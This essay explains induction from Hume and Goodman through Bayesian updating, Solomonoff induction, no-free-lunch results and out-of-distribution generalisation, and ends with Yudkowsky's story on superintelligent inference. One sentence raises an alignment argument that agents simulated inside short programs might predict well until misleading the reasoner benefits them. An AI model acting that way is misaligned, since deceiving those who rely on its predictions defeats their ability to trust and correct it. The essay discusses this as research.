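# What highly capable AI systems can and cannot infer about cases they have not observed

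## What does it mean to infer an unobserved case from a pattern?

Induction means drawing a conclusion about cases one has not observed from cases one has. A doctor uses induction when she expects a drug to work on the next patient because it worked on earlier ones, and so does a computer program that forecasts tomorrow's rain from past measurements. The conclusion can be false even if every observation behind it is true. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that use machine learning depend on induction because engineers train them on a finite set of examples and then use them on cases outside it. As these systems grow more capable, it matters how much they could infer about cases they have not observed. Philosophers argued about the general form of that question for two centuries before anyone built a learning machine.

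A small example shows the difficulty. A researcher measures some quantity at moments 1, 2 and 3 and gets 2, 4 and 6. The points lie on the straight line y = 2x, and most people would expect 8 at moment 4. But the curve

y = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

passes through the same three points whatever number one chooses for c, because the added term is zero at 1, 2 and 3. At moment 4 the added term equals 6c. With c = 1 the fourth value is 14, with c = −1 it is 2, and any other value v comes out if one sets c to (v − 8)/6. A measurement at moment 4 would settle c. It would leave the fifth value just as open, since one can then add a term that is zero at all four moments and start again.

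Each of these curves is a hypothesis, a candidate rule that assigns probabilities to what a researcher will observe. When hypotheses fit all the available data but disagree about unobserved cases, the data underdetermine the answer. Anyone who says 8 is relying on something besides the three measurements, perhaps a preference for simple rules or knowledge of what the quantity is.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

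In a deductive inference, true premises guarantee a true conclusion. If all As are Bs and this is an A, then this is a B. An inductive inference can have true premises and a false conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of Louise, a Flemish college student. In the example, 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, so one infers that Louise does, but she may be among the other 4 per cent.

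Abduction is inference to the best explanation of what has been observed. In an example from the same article, Tim and Harry have ended their friendship after a terrible row, and then someone sees them jogging together. We naturally conclude that they have made up, because that best explains the sighting, not because we have statistics about rows and joggers. If we then learn that they are former business partners with money matters to settle, the jogging has another explanation and the conclusion loses its support. An added premise can undermine an inductive or abductive inference in this way, but not a valid deduction.

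Charles Sanders Peirce, the philosopher who coined the word "abduction", used it for forming explanatory hypotheses, which deduction and induction would then test. Philosophers now mostly use the word for judging which explanation is best. In Peirce's schema, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* sets it out, a reasoner starts with a surprising fact C, adds the premise that C would be a matter of course if A were true, and concludes that there is reason to suspect A. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that A already appears in the second premise, so the reasoner must have thought of it beforehand. The schema therefore doesn't explain the hard part, which is how the reasoner comes up with A.

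A reasoner predicting an unobserved case can only choose among the hypotheses it has, so it may settle on what Bas van Fraassen calls "the best of a bad lot". When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier separately proposed an eighth planet, and astronomers soon found Neptune. Someone who hadn't thought of another planet would have had to choose among explanations that left out the right one.

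The encyclopedia uses "induction" only for inferences that rest purely on statistics. Leah Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* applies the word to any inference from the observed to the unobserved or to a general law. This wider sense is more useful for machine prediction, where it is often hard to tell whether a system has relied on frequencies or on something like an explanation.

### Hume's problem

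The Scottish philosopher David Hume made the best-known argument that no process of reasoning justifies such inferences, publishing it in 1739 and again in a shorter form in 1748. *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, the 1748 version, uses bread as an example. Bread of a certain colour and consistency has nourished Hume in the past, and he expects the next loaf that looks the same to nourish him too. These are two different propositions, and Hume asks what argument leads from one to the other. It seems to need the premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which Henderson calls the Uniformity Principle.

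Hume allows two kinds of reasoning that might establish the principle that the future will conform to the past. Demonstrative reasoning, the kind used in geometry, proves only what one cannot deny without contradiction, and one can suppose without contradiction that nature will change its course. For example, one can clearly imagine something that falls from the clouds and resembles snow except that it tastes of salt. The other kind, reasoning from experience, already assumes that the future will conform to the past, so using it to establish the principle is circular. Replying that induction has worked well so far is circular too, because it again infers unobserved cases from observed ones.

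Hume did not advise anyone to stop inferring the future from the past. He wrote that he was quite satisfied with such inferences in practice, but as a philosopher he wanted to know their foundation. He attributed them to custom, which he considered a natural instinct, and pointed out that an infant who has touched a candle flame avoids candles without needing an argument.

Hume argued that reason without observation yields no knowledge of causes and effects, however strong the reason is. His example is Adam, who could not have told by looking at clear, flowing water that he would drown in it, even if his powers of reason had been perfect from the start. The claim concerns a reasoner with no relevant experience, so it does not settle how much a perfect reasoner could infer from a little experience.

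Probability theory offers the most instructive reply. Henderson illustrates it with an urn that contains white and black balls in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and draws again. A Bayesian reasoner begins with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before it sees the data, and updates by Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence, and P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. If the prior treats every proportion of white balls as equally likely, then after n white balls in N draws, the probability that the next ball is white is (n + 1)/(N + 2). With 90 white balls in 100 draws, that is 91/102, or about 0.89. Even with 100 in 100, it is about 0.99.

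This mathematical route from past to future does not escape Hume's dilemma, because it needs at least two assumptions about the world. The first is that the order of the draws makes no difference, which would be false if someone swapped the balls halfway through. The second is the prior. In a family of rules that Rudolf Carnap studied, the probability becomes (n + k)/(N + 2k), as though the reasoner had already seen k balls of each colour. With k = 1 this is the formula above. With k = 100, a run of 100 white balls in 100 draws gives only 200/300, or about 0.67. Two reasoners who use these different values of k both follow the rules of probability correctly, and they disagree because their priors differ. Henderson notes that philosophers have largely given up looking for a prior that reason alone would determine. Colin Howson takes the more modest position that inductive reasoning is sound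 given appropriate premises, which leaves open where those premises come from.

Other philosophers accept the circularity, arguing that a rule of inference may support its own reliability as long as the argument does not use its conclusion as a premise. But bad rules can support themselves in the same way. A counterinductivist expects past patterns to reverse. His method has mostly failed, so by his own rule it will now succeed. David Papineau concedes that the circular argument persuades no sceptic and values it only as a check on whether people's existing beliefs are consistent. The argument does not help a predictor choose between rival rules, which it has to do all the time.

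### Goodman's "grue"

In 1955 the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that even if we set aside Hume's doubt and assume that patterns continue, this does not settle which predictions to make. Call an object "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a certain time t, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before t. Every emerald observed before t is then both green and grue. If the green pattern continues, an emerald first observed after t will be green, but if the grue pattern continues, it will be blue. Neither pattern requires an emerald to change colour, because they differ only on the colour of emeralds that nobody observed before t.

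The form of the words cannot show which pattern to extend. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition includes a date, but "green" can be defined the same way. If "bleen" means blue if observed before t and otherwise green, then "green" means grue if observed before t and otherwise bleen. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Grue plays the same role as the curves above with c other than zero, since it agrees with the favoured rule on every observed case and differs from it elsewhere.

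Henderson gives the less contrived example of a person who has been under 40 on every birthday so far, which is no reason to expect the same of the next one. People recognize this immediately because they know that everyone gets a year older each birthday. Several philosophers, including Elliott Sober, John Norton and Samir Okasha, conclude that no single Uniformity Principle underlies all induction. Instead, each inference rests on a specific assumption about its subject, and that assumption rests on further inferences. This replaces Hume's circle with a regress, and they disagree about whether a regress is any better. Either way, the principle that the future resembles the past yields no predictions until someone specifies in what respect.

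### How a machine learns to predict

A machine-learning model is a mathematical formula with many adjustable values, called parameters. To train one that tells cats from dogs, engineers collect photographs and label each one correctly. A program runs a photograph through the formula, which at first gives a roughly random guess, and measures how far the guess is from the label. It then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would have made the error smaller, and moves each one a little in the better direction. The errors shrink over many repetitions. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained in the same way, except that the input is a stretch of text and the label is whatever came next. Engineers then test the model on examples they held back, since a model could do well on its training examples by memorising them.

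Training is like choosing a curve through the three points. Many parameter settings fit the training examples equally well but disagree elsewhere, and training ends on one of them. Which one depends on the form of the formula, the parameters' starting values and how the program adjusts them. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the same data equally well. For example, a learner that can represent only straight lines will answer 8. Every learner needs such a bias, as the no-free-lunch theorem makes precise. Solomonoff induction, one influential ideal, favours rules with short descriptions.

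The usual theory assumes that the training examples are independent draws from a single probability distribution, the training distribution. Engineers normally draw the held-back examples from it too, so a good test score supports predictions about more cases of the same kind. Cases that the training distribution produces rarely or never are out-of-distribution (OOD). Researchers apply the term both to single cases and to whole collections. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats detection as a statistical test of whether one case came from the training distribution or a different one. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) uses the term "OOD generalisation" whenever the training and test distributions differ. A collection can be OOD even when each case in it is ordinary. For example, a model trained on nine cats for every dog faces a new distribution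 if it is then given nine dogs for every cat.

Interpolation and extrapolation are older terms. When one quantity is measured over time, predicting its value at time 2.5 from measurements at times 1, 2 and 3 is interpolation, and predicting its value at time 4 is extrapolation. With more quantities, researchers often draw the boundary at the convex hull of the training cases, which in two dimensions is the region inside a rubber band stretched round the points. This boundary is not the same as the one between in-distribution and OOD cases. For example, if all the training cases lie on a ring, the centre is inside the hull even though the distribution never produces a case there.

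In high dimensions, predictions can succeed even for cases outside the hull. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that above about 100 dimensions a new case almost never falls inside the hull, even when it comes from the training distribution. If points are spread evenly through a ball of d dimensions, it takes more than roughly 2^(d/2)/d training cases before a new one is likely to fall inside. At 100 dimensions that is about 11 trillion. They also tested ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, using the internal features of a trained network. With 10 of those features, chosen at random, 90 per cent of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images; with 30 features, 1 per cent did. Image models still work well, so being outside the hull is a poor sign that a prediction will fail. The everyday sense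 of extrapolation, prediction beyond the range of the observed cases, is still useful when only a few quantities matter and we know which ones.

It can be hard to tell whether a case lies outside the training data, because the answer depends on how the case is described. Suppose a model predicts how fast laundry dries, and its designers record two features of the air each day: the water vapour it holds and the most it could hold at that temperature. On the training days, the air could hold between 8 and 15 grams per kilogram, and it held between 50 and 90 per cent of that. On a later, hotter day, the air could hold 27 grams and holds 19. Both numbers are far above any in the training data, but their ratio, the relative humidity, is about 70 per cent, in the middle of the training range. If drying depended only on relative humidity, this would be a familiar case, but if it also depended on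 the absolute amounts, describing the day by its relative humidity alone would hide how much it differs from the training days.

Climate scientists face the same choice between descriptions. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021) reports that specific humidity, the amount of water vapour in the air, spans a considerably wider range as the simulated climate warms. Dividing it by its saturation value gives relative humidity, which brings the data back to a common scale. *Navigating the Noise* (2023) notes that the distribution of relative humidity changes very little in warmer climates, so a model that uses it as input encounters fewer out-of-distribution cases. The physics of air gives a reason to trust this description. Data from the cooler climate alone could not have given one, just as observing green emeralds cannot rule out that emeralds are grue.

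A model also forms its own descriptions of cases during training, and these need not match the ones people use. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) covers more than 700 tasks that test models on materials unlike those in the training data. Even simple models did well on most tasks where the test materials came from chemical or structural groups absent from training. In the space of representations, the test materials from the successful tasks lay largely within the region of the training materials, and those from the failed tasks did not, so much of the apparent extrapolation was closer to interpolation. The dependence on description also makes it harder to detect unusual cases automatically. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that many detectors check whether a case produces unusual features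 inside the model, but a case from a different source can produce ordinary features if the model never learned the ones that would distinguish it.

### Four things that can limit a predictor

A prediction about an unobserved case may go wrong because data are missing. Two rules can fit every observation so far and disagree about the next case, as the rules that give 8 and 14 do. Nothing in the observations can then distinguish the two rules, which was Adam's position with water.

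A poor prior can cause errors even when data are plentiful. Someone who considers only straight lines has given every other curve a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. Evidence can correct a less extreme prior, but it may take a lot. The urn reasoner with k = 100 will eventually approach the right answer, after many more draws than the one with k = 1. Data and priors can also compensate for each other to some extent. The laundry model had no data from hot days, and a well-founded preference for ratios would have made up for that.

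Sometimes the data and the prior together determine the answer, but working it out takes more computation than the reasoner has. For example, a known program might turn a secret 128-bit number into an endless stream of decimal digits. The first hundred digits would normally be enough to identify the secret number, and therefore every later digit. But a reasoner limited to trial and error would face about 3.4 × 10^38 candidates. More observations would not help, though a faster computer or a better method might.

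Finally, the world can change, so that a rule that held throughout the observations stops holding. Many changes, such as the seasons, follow rules that show up in the record, and a predictor that misses one of these changes fails because of one of the other three limits. The harder case is a change that nothing in the record foreshadows, such as a stranger emptying the urn between draws.

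## How would an ideal reasoner get from data to a general rule?

An ideal reasoner has unlimited memory and computing time and never misapplies the laws of probability. Its errors can therefore come only from its data, its prior or a change in the world. Mathematicians have described one such reasoner exactly and proved limits on its prediction errors. Nobody can build it, but it provides a standard for judging how much more a very intelligent system could infer from the same data.

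### Counting evidence in bits

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow when it compares two hypotheses directly. Dividing the rule for hypothesis A by the rule for hypothesis B cancels P(E) and leaves

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The left side is the odds of A against B after the evidence. The first factor on the right is the odds beforehand, and the second is how many times more probable the evidence is under A than under B. Taking base-2 logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and puts each term in bits. One bit of evidence for A doubles its odds, and ten bits multiply them by 1,024.

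Suppose hypothesis A is that a coin always lands heads, and hypothesis B is that it is fair. A head has probability 1 under A and 1/2 under B, so each head is one bit of evidence for A over B. A single tail eliminates A. If A is instead that the coin lands heads 75 per cent of the time, each head is log₂(0.75/0.5), or about 0.58, bits of evidence for A, and each tail is one bit against it. If this version of A is true, the evidence for it grows on average by 0.75 × 0.58 − 0.25 × 1, or about 0.19, bits per toss.

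Priors can also be measured in bits. Suppose the reasoner gives each hypothesis a prior of 2^(−L), where L is its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down. A hypothesis 20 bits longer than its rival starts 2^20, or 1,048,576, to one behind. That handicap is smaller than it sounds, because 20 bits is only two and a half typed characters. Twenty bits of evidence would make the two equally likely, and 10 more would put the longer one 1,024 to one ahead. If the longer hypothesis is "always heads" and the rival is "fair", 20 heads in a row provide the first 20 bits. If the longer one is "75 per cent heads", it takes about 106 tosses on average of a coin with that bias.

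Hutter (2007) points out in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that Bayes' rule does not require this prior or any other. The choice of 2^(−L) therefore needs a separate justification.

### Solomonoff induction

The American researcher Ray Solomonoff proposed a complete method of prediction built on this prior, publishing it in 1964. Its hypotheses are computer programs, all of them, written for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program given enough time and memory. The data are a string of 0s and 1s, which can encode anything from coin tosses to photographs. The reasoner finds every program whose output begins with the data observed so far and gives each one a weight of 2^(−length). It then takes a weighted vote on the next bit. In symbols, the total weight behind a string x is

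M(x) = sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x

and the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)), where x1 means x followed by a 1. To avoid counting a program twice, the sum leaves out any program that would still print x if one cut off its last bit.

Suppose only three programs fit the data. One is 10 bits long and prints a 1 next. The other two, of 12 and 13 bits, print a 0. Their weights are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1, so the reasoner gives a 1 a probability of 8/11, or about 73 per cent. If a 0 appears instead, the 10-bit program is ruled out, and the 12-bit program is then twice as probable as the 13-bit one.

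One argument for these weights, given by Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, starts by treating all programs of some great length, say 1,000 bits, as equally likely. If a program needs only 10 bits, the other 990 can take any values, so 2^990 of the long programs behave exactly as it does. A program that needs 12 bits has only a quarter as many copies. Treating the long programs as equally likely therefore gives more weight to shorter programs, and each extra bit a program needs halves its weight.

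This preference applies to the curves through 2, 4 and 6. The line y = 2x needs no value for c, while a curve with an arbitrary 30-digit c takes about 100 extra bits for the digits alone. There are a great many such curves, but each gives a different fourth value, so no single value gets much support. A program could also store the data and print them, but for a long patterned record that takes far more bits than stating the pattern.

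Since every program is on the list from the start, the reasoner never has to invent a hypothesis. If some program describes the truth, the reasoner is already considering it. The reasoner can also represent chance. Rathmanner and Hutter report that a weighted mixture of all deterministic programs gives the same probabilities, up to a constant factor, as a mixture of all computable probabilistic rules.

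The reasoner never becomes entirely sure that a pattern will continue. After n ones in a row, it gives a zero a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the length of the shortest program that prints n. It therefore considers an exception more likely after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because "a million ones, then a zero" has a shorter description. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this odd result. Both probabilities are tiny, and a reasoner that had lost count of its observations would average over the possible counts, which would remove the difference.

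### A limit on the total error

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this method's errors have a finite total. Solomonoff (2008), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, restates the theorem. Suppose some process generates bits according to a computable rule, possibly a probabilistic one. At each step, take the difference between the probability that the reasoner gives to a 1 and the true probability, and square it. Add up these squares over the whole infinite sequence and average over the sequences the process might produce. The result is at most about

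(ln 2 / 2) × K ≈ 0.347 × K

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the process. Slides by Hutter (2000), *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, give the same figure, which holds up to a constant that does not depend on the process. Rathmanner and Hutter print K ln 2, but at each step they add the squared difference for a 0 to the one for a 1. With binary data that doubles the sum, so their limit is the same one.

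The limit comes from the weight of the true process in the reasoner's mixture of hypotheses, which is about 2^(−K). Because of this weight, the mixture always gives the data at least 2^(−K) times the probability that the true process gives them, so the evidence favoring the true process over the mixture can never exceed K bits. Each time the reasoner's probability differs from the true one by d, that evidence grows by at least 2d²/ln 2 bits on average. The sum of all the d² therefore cannot exceed K × ln 2 / 2 on average.

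Suppose a process has K = 1,000 bits, about 125 typed characters. The total is then at most about 347. A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01 to that total, so on average no more than about 34,700 predictions can be off by 0.1 or more, however long the sequence runs. The count is simpler for a deterministic process. Whenever the programs holding most of the weight predict the wrong bit, at least half of the remaining weight disappears. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2^(−1,000), because the true program is never eliminated, so the reasoner can guess wrong at most 1,000 times. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* likewise states that the number of errors is of the order of K.

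For short records, however, the theorem guarantees almost nothing. Someone who always answers "50 per cent" is never off by more than 0.5, and so adds at most 0.25 per bit to the total. With K = 1,000, this person stays within the limit of 347 for the first 1,386 bits without learning anything. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* therefore treats the theorem as a justification for using the method on long sequences from simple sources.

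The theorem compares the reasoner's probabilities with the true probabilities, not with the outcomes, so a small total error doesn't mean that the reasoner can foresee what will happen. If the process is a fair coin, the reasoner soon learns to assign heads a probability of 50 per cent, but its guesses are still wrong about half the time.

The theorem also does not determine which predictions will be wrong. A program well under 1,000 bits long can print a million zeros and then switch to an intricate pattern. The reasoner would predict the zeros almost perfectly and make most of its mistakes after the switch, and the total would still be within the limit. Solomonoff gives the example of a system that has answered many questions about algebra with small errors and then gets questions about linguistics. The theorem still holds because a process that can answer both kinds of question has a longer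 description, so K was larger than it seemed. This is of little help to the user, who did not know K beforehand and saw only the good record in algebra. The uncertainty about when errors will occur matters for an argument from alignment research that agents simulated inside some short programs might predict well until misleading the reasoner would benefit them.

When the past is informative, a tighter limit on future errors is possible. Rathmanner and Hutter give one that replaces K with the length of the shortest program for the process *given the data so far*, plus the bits needed to specify how much data there is. Their example is a sequence that repeats one complicated picture of about a million bits. The original limit allows an enormous number of errors. Once the reasoner has seen the picture, a short program can produce the rest of the sequence by copying it, so the new limit on future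 errors is very small. If the future differs greatly from the past, the past data shorten the program very little, and the new limit is hardly better than the old one.

Users often care about only some of the bits. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) considers a program that learns to tell black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but the sequence the reasoner sees includes the films, and any realistic process for generating films has a huge K. The standard limit is therefore almost useless for the labels. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove a separate limit that depends only on the classifier's length k, provided that the classifier runs within a fixed time limit. This limit on the total squared error for the labels grows roughly as k³, times a smaller factor, whatever the films are. For arbitrary patterns in a sequence,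 the limit they can prove grows exponentially with k. They also show that the total unsquared error on the labels can grow without limit, though very slowly, even when the correct label is always 0. The guarantee for the predictions that matter can therefore be much weaker than the guarantee for the whole sequence.

### Three objections

No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. It requires knowing which programs will eventually print the data, and no general procedure can determine whether a program that has printed nothing for a long time ever will. A computer can approach M(x) from below by running more programs for longer, but it cannot calculate how close its estimate is.

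Solomonoff replied that the method can still serve as a "gold standard". Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to searching every line of play in chess to the end of the game. That search would give perfect moves, and although no machine can do it, programs that search part of the way beat world champions. The minimum description length principle approximates Solomonoff induction by choosing, from a restricted set of rules, the one that gives the shortest combined description of the rule and the data. Context tree weighting, another approximation, averages efficiently over a large family of rules that predict the next symbol from the last few. But Rathmanner and Hutter concede that the approximations remain either infeasible or fairly crude.

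K also depends on the programming language. A rule that takes one line in one language may take a page in another, and a language with a short word for "grue" would make the grue hypothesis the simpler one. Any universal language can run programs written in any other through an interpreter, a program that translates as it runs, so changing the language changes K by no more than the interpreter's length. The usual reply is that enough data will overcome this difference. But an interpreter of 10,000 bits could raise K from 1,000 to 11,000 and the limit on total squared error from 347 to about 3,800. Rathmanner and Hutter admit that for a short record, one can always find a language that makes any chosen continuation the most probable.

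Solomonoff regarded this freedom as useful. Researchers can build their knowledge of the subject into the language by giving short names to concepts likely to help, which lowers K. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest putting existing scientific knowledge in front of the new data, so that the record is never short. Both proposals make the method more practical, but they do so by giving it knowledge that someone had to acquire earlier.

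Each reply is reasonable alone, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2023) argues that they are in tension. The reply to uncomputability is to use computable approximations, and the reply to language dependence is that reasoners who start with different languages converge as data accumulate. But the convergence result applies to the uncomputable ideal, and computable approximations do not always converge. Someone who builds an approximation therefore cannot assume that the choice of language will stop mattering.

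A third objection is that the theorem assumes a computable process, and the world may not be computable. Rathmanner and Hutter reply that every physical system we know of is computable. They also give a stronger argument, which holds whether or not the world is computable. If a computable *method of prediction* takes 1,000 bits to write down, Solomonoff's reasoner falls behind it by at most about 1,000 bits of evidence in total. The reasoner might still predict badly in an uncomputable world, but over a long enough record no computable method would do much better.

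This argument does not show that the world favours simple rules. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) concludes that Solomonoff's theory does not justify Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler hypotheses. The theory's seemingly neutral measure of simplicity is better understood as an assumption that the process generating the data is computable. This is much weaker than assuming "the next value will be 8", but the reasoner still has to assume it before seeing any data.

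### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996 David Wolpert published a theorem that seems to rule out any kind of general learning. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) states it for problems with yes-or-no labels, where every learner's accuracy on unseen cases is 50 per cent when averaged over all possible problems.

Suppose, for example, that there are five cases, each labeled "yes" or "no", and a learner sees the labels of four. Two complete sets of labels agree with what it has seen, one with "yes" for the fifth case and one with "no". Both count equally in the average, so whatever the learner answers, it is right in one and wrong in the other. A counterinductivist, who expects past patterns to reverse, therefore does as well on average as any other learner. Greater intelligence would not help, because the four labels carry no information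 about the fifth.

The crucial step is averaging over every set of labels with equal weight. This amounts to adopting a prior that looks neutral but assumes that no case has anything to do with any other. Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate this with 1,000 draws from an urn. A reasoner could treat every *number* of black balls from 0 to 1,000 as equally likely, or every *sequence* of colours. Only one sequence has no black balls, but about 10^300 have exactly 500, so a reasoner who treats all sequences as equally likely is nearly certain, before drawing anything, that about half the draws will be black. After 999 white balls, this reasoner still gives the next ball a 50 per cent chance of being white. Carnap's formula (n + k)/(N + 2k) gives the same result when k is made infinitely large.

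Solomonoff's prior does not treat all sequences alike, so the theorem does not apply to it. Rathmanner and Hutter dismiss the uniform prior as absurd for the real world, where we have seen only black ravens and nobody thinks the next one is equally likely to be any colour. Their objection is a claim about the world, and Goldblum and colleagues set out to measure how far real data depart from the uniform case.

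### Measuring how compressible real data are

Almost no string chosen at random has a short description, because there are far fewer short programs than strings to describe. At most one random string in about 500,000 can be compressed by 20 bits or more. If real datasets were drawn uniformly at random, as the no-free-lunch theorem supposes, practically none would compress.

Goldblum and colleagues tested this by using trained neural networks to compress labels. If a network gives the correct label a probability p, a suitable code can store that label in about log₂(1/p) bits. At p = 0.9 that is 0.15 bits, compared with one bit for a plain yes or no. For a fair comparison, the total must also include the network, which Goldblum and colleagues compressed too, and the program that unpacks it. On most of the datasets they tried, which included tables of records and the photograph collections CIFAR-10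 and CIFAR-100, this total was much smaller than the space needed to list the labels directly. This let them reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that the image labels were random.

A learner could still prefer the wrong kind of structure, so researchers also examined what neural networks prefer. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column, and trained an image-recognition network on the pictures. Such networks are designed to detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, but they still predicted well even though neighbouring pixels in these pictures had no special connection. A mathematical limit on their error rates, based only on how far the trained networks could be compressed, came close to the actual rates. This suggests that a general preference for simple rules explained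 nearly all of their success.

Language models showed a similar preference. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They then measured the probability that the versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, assigned to each sequence. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for the sequence grew longer, much as it does under Solomonoff's prior, and the largest version favoured simple sequences more than the smallest did. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, with random parameters, produced repetitive strings far more often than chance would. By Wolpert's theorem, such a network's guesses must average exactly 50 per cent accuracy over all ten-bit strings, but they can be more accurate than that on simple strings.

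These results are good evidence that the uniform average poorly describes the problems people give to learning systems, but weaker evidence about problems in general. People assemble a dataset because they expect the inputs to help predict the labels, so the available collections probably over-represent learnable problems. The formulas used with GPT-3 also have no loops and cover only a small part of what programs can do. Generalizing from the datasets measured so far to the next one is itself induction, so it cannot answer Hume's challenge to induction.

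Compressibility also leaves many choices open. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which two simple rules fit the same data almost equally well, though they did not test the claims of Goldblum and colleagues. The rules are the wave sin x and the polynomial x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!, which is the first five terms of an infinite series that equals sin x. Between −π and π the two differ by about 1 per cent at most, but at 3π the wave is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. A network trained on the wave between −π and π had an error of 0.3 per cent in that range and 156 per cent between π and 3π. An identical network given sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x had an error of 0.3 per cent in both ranges.

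Aguilar and colleagues distinguish this problem from the no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert's theorem applies when every possible labelling is allowed, so an assumption such as smoothness is enough to rule it out. Their problem arises with just two smooth rules, and if the measurements are noisy enough, only data from outside the training range can show which rule is correct. A preference for short descriptions does not obviously help either, since "add up all the terms" and "stop after five" are about equally long. If one is three bits shorter, its prior odds are eight to one, which leaves a real chance that it is wrong.

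### What more intelligence could improve

A real system can improve on its rivals by searching better, because a reasoner that finds a short program the others have missed will predict better from the same data. Solomonoff describes the practical task as finding a set of programs with as much total weight as possible in the time available, and he notes that nobody can know whether a given program has the most weight. This search is how a reasoner comes up with hypotheses, a step Peirce's schema left out, and there is a lot of room to improve it.

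However, more computing power helps only slowly. Levin complexity, a computable substitute for K, scores each program by its length plus the logarithm of its running time. In a search that tries programs in order of this score, a thousand times more computing extends the search by only about 10 bits, since 2^10 is 1,024. That is enough to reach programs 10 bits longer or programs that run a thousand times longer. A system that can tell which programs are promising without trying them all could go much further, and this ability probably accounts for most of the advantage of intelligence over brute force. Running time also matters for current networks. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do a limited amount of computation on each input. They therefore cannot carry out many short procedures that take a long time to run, even when those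 procedures would generalise well.

A reasoner cannot get its prior by searching through hypotheses. Suppose two reasoners have unlimited computing power and the same data, but describe hypotheses in different languages, so that each initially favours a different hypothesis by 50 bits. Further thought will not bring them to agree, because neither has made a mistake. They need observations that the two hypotheses predict differently, and either reasoner would need about 50 bits of evidence against its preferred hypothesis to reach even odds. A system that has already learned a great deal about the world may begin with a much better prior than one that has not, but that advantage comes from earlier data and the assumptions used to interpret them.

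## How little data would a far more intelligent reasoner need?

A better search for hypotheses can make up for some missing data. The best-known claim about how much is in *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He argues that even Albert Einstein used his observations very inefficiently, and that a Bayesian superintelligence, a reasoner far beyond any human that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, would do much better. Yudkowsky claims that if it watched webcam video of a falling apple, it would be considering general relativity by the third frame. Physicists took more than two centuries to get from Newton's theory of gravity to general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory in which mass curves space and time.

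In Yudkowsky's story, astronomers on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 see stars brighten or dim, one every second. After about a month and a half they have 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns with 32 bits in each cell. After years of work, two theories remain. One treats the grid as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other treats it as a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to a fixed rule. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional theory. From further grids, physicists work out the laws of the senders' world, and humanity outwits the senders, who are slow and not very bright. Yudkowsky wants readers to picture a superintelligence in humanity's place and humanity in the senders'.

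Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from finite data. On average, one bit of data can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability. But 4,194,304 bits could single out one hypothesis among 2^4,194,304 equally likely ones, which is far more than the people in the story achieve. He objects that people hear that a limit exists and assume it is near human performance.

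He adds two qualifications that matter for the apple. Redundant data carry no more information than their compressed version, and a reasoner can learn nothing about a quantity from a bit that is uncorrelated with it. The story's moral also leaves out that a planet of brilliant people failed to decide between the two theories in ten years of thought, and did so only after receiving 128 new bits.

### Three frames of a falling apple

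A reasoner can list a hypothesis, favour it over its rivals, or confirm it. Listing a hypothesis takes no data. Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein used it in general relativity, and a reasoner using Solomonoff induction has every computable theory on its list before it sees any data. Listing is harder for a reasoner with limited computing power, which has to pick general relativity out of a vast number of candidates as worth working through. Favouring general relativity means giving it more probability than its rivals, and either the prior or the data could lead a reasoner to do that. Confirming it takes observations that general relativity predicts and its rivals do not.

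Yudkowsky writes that general relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration" for the reasoner watching the video, though perhaps behind Newton's theory. On this account, the reasoner would do more than list general relativity as a possibility, but would be far from confirming it.

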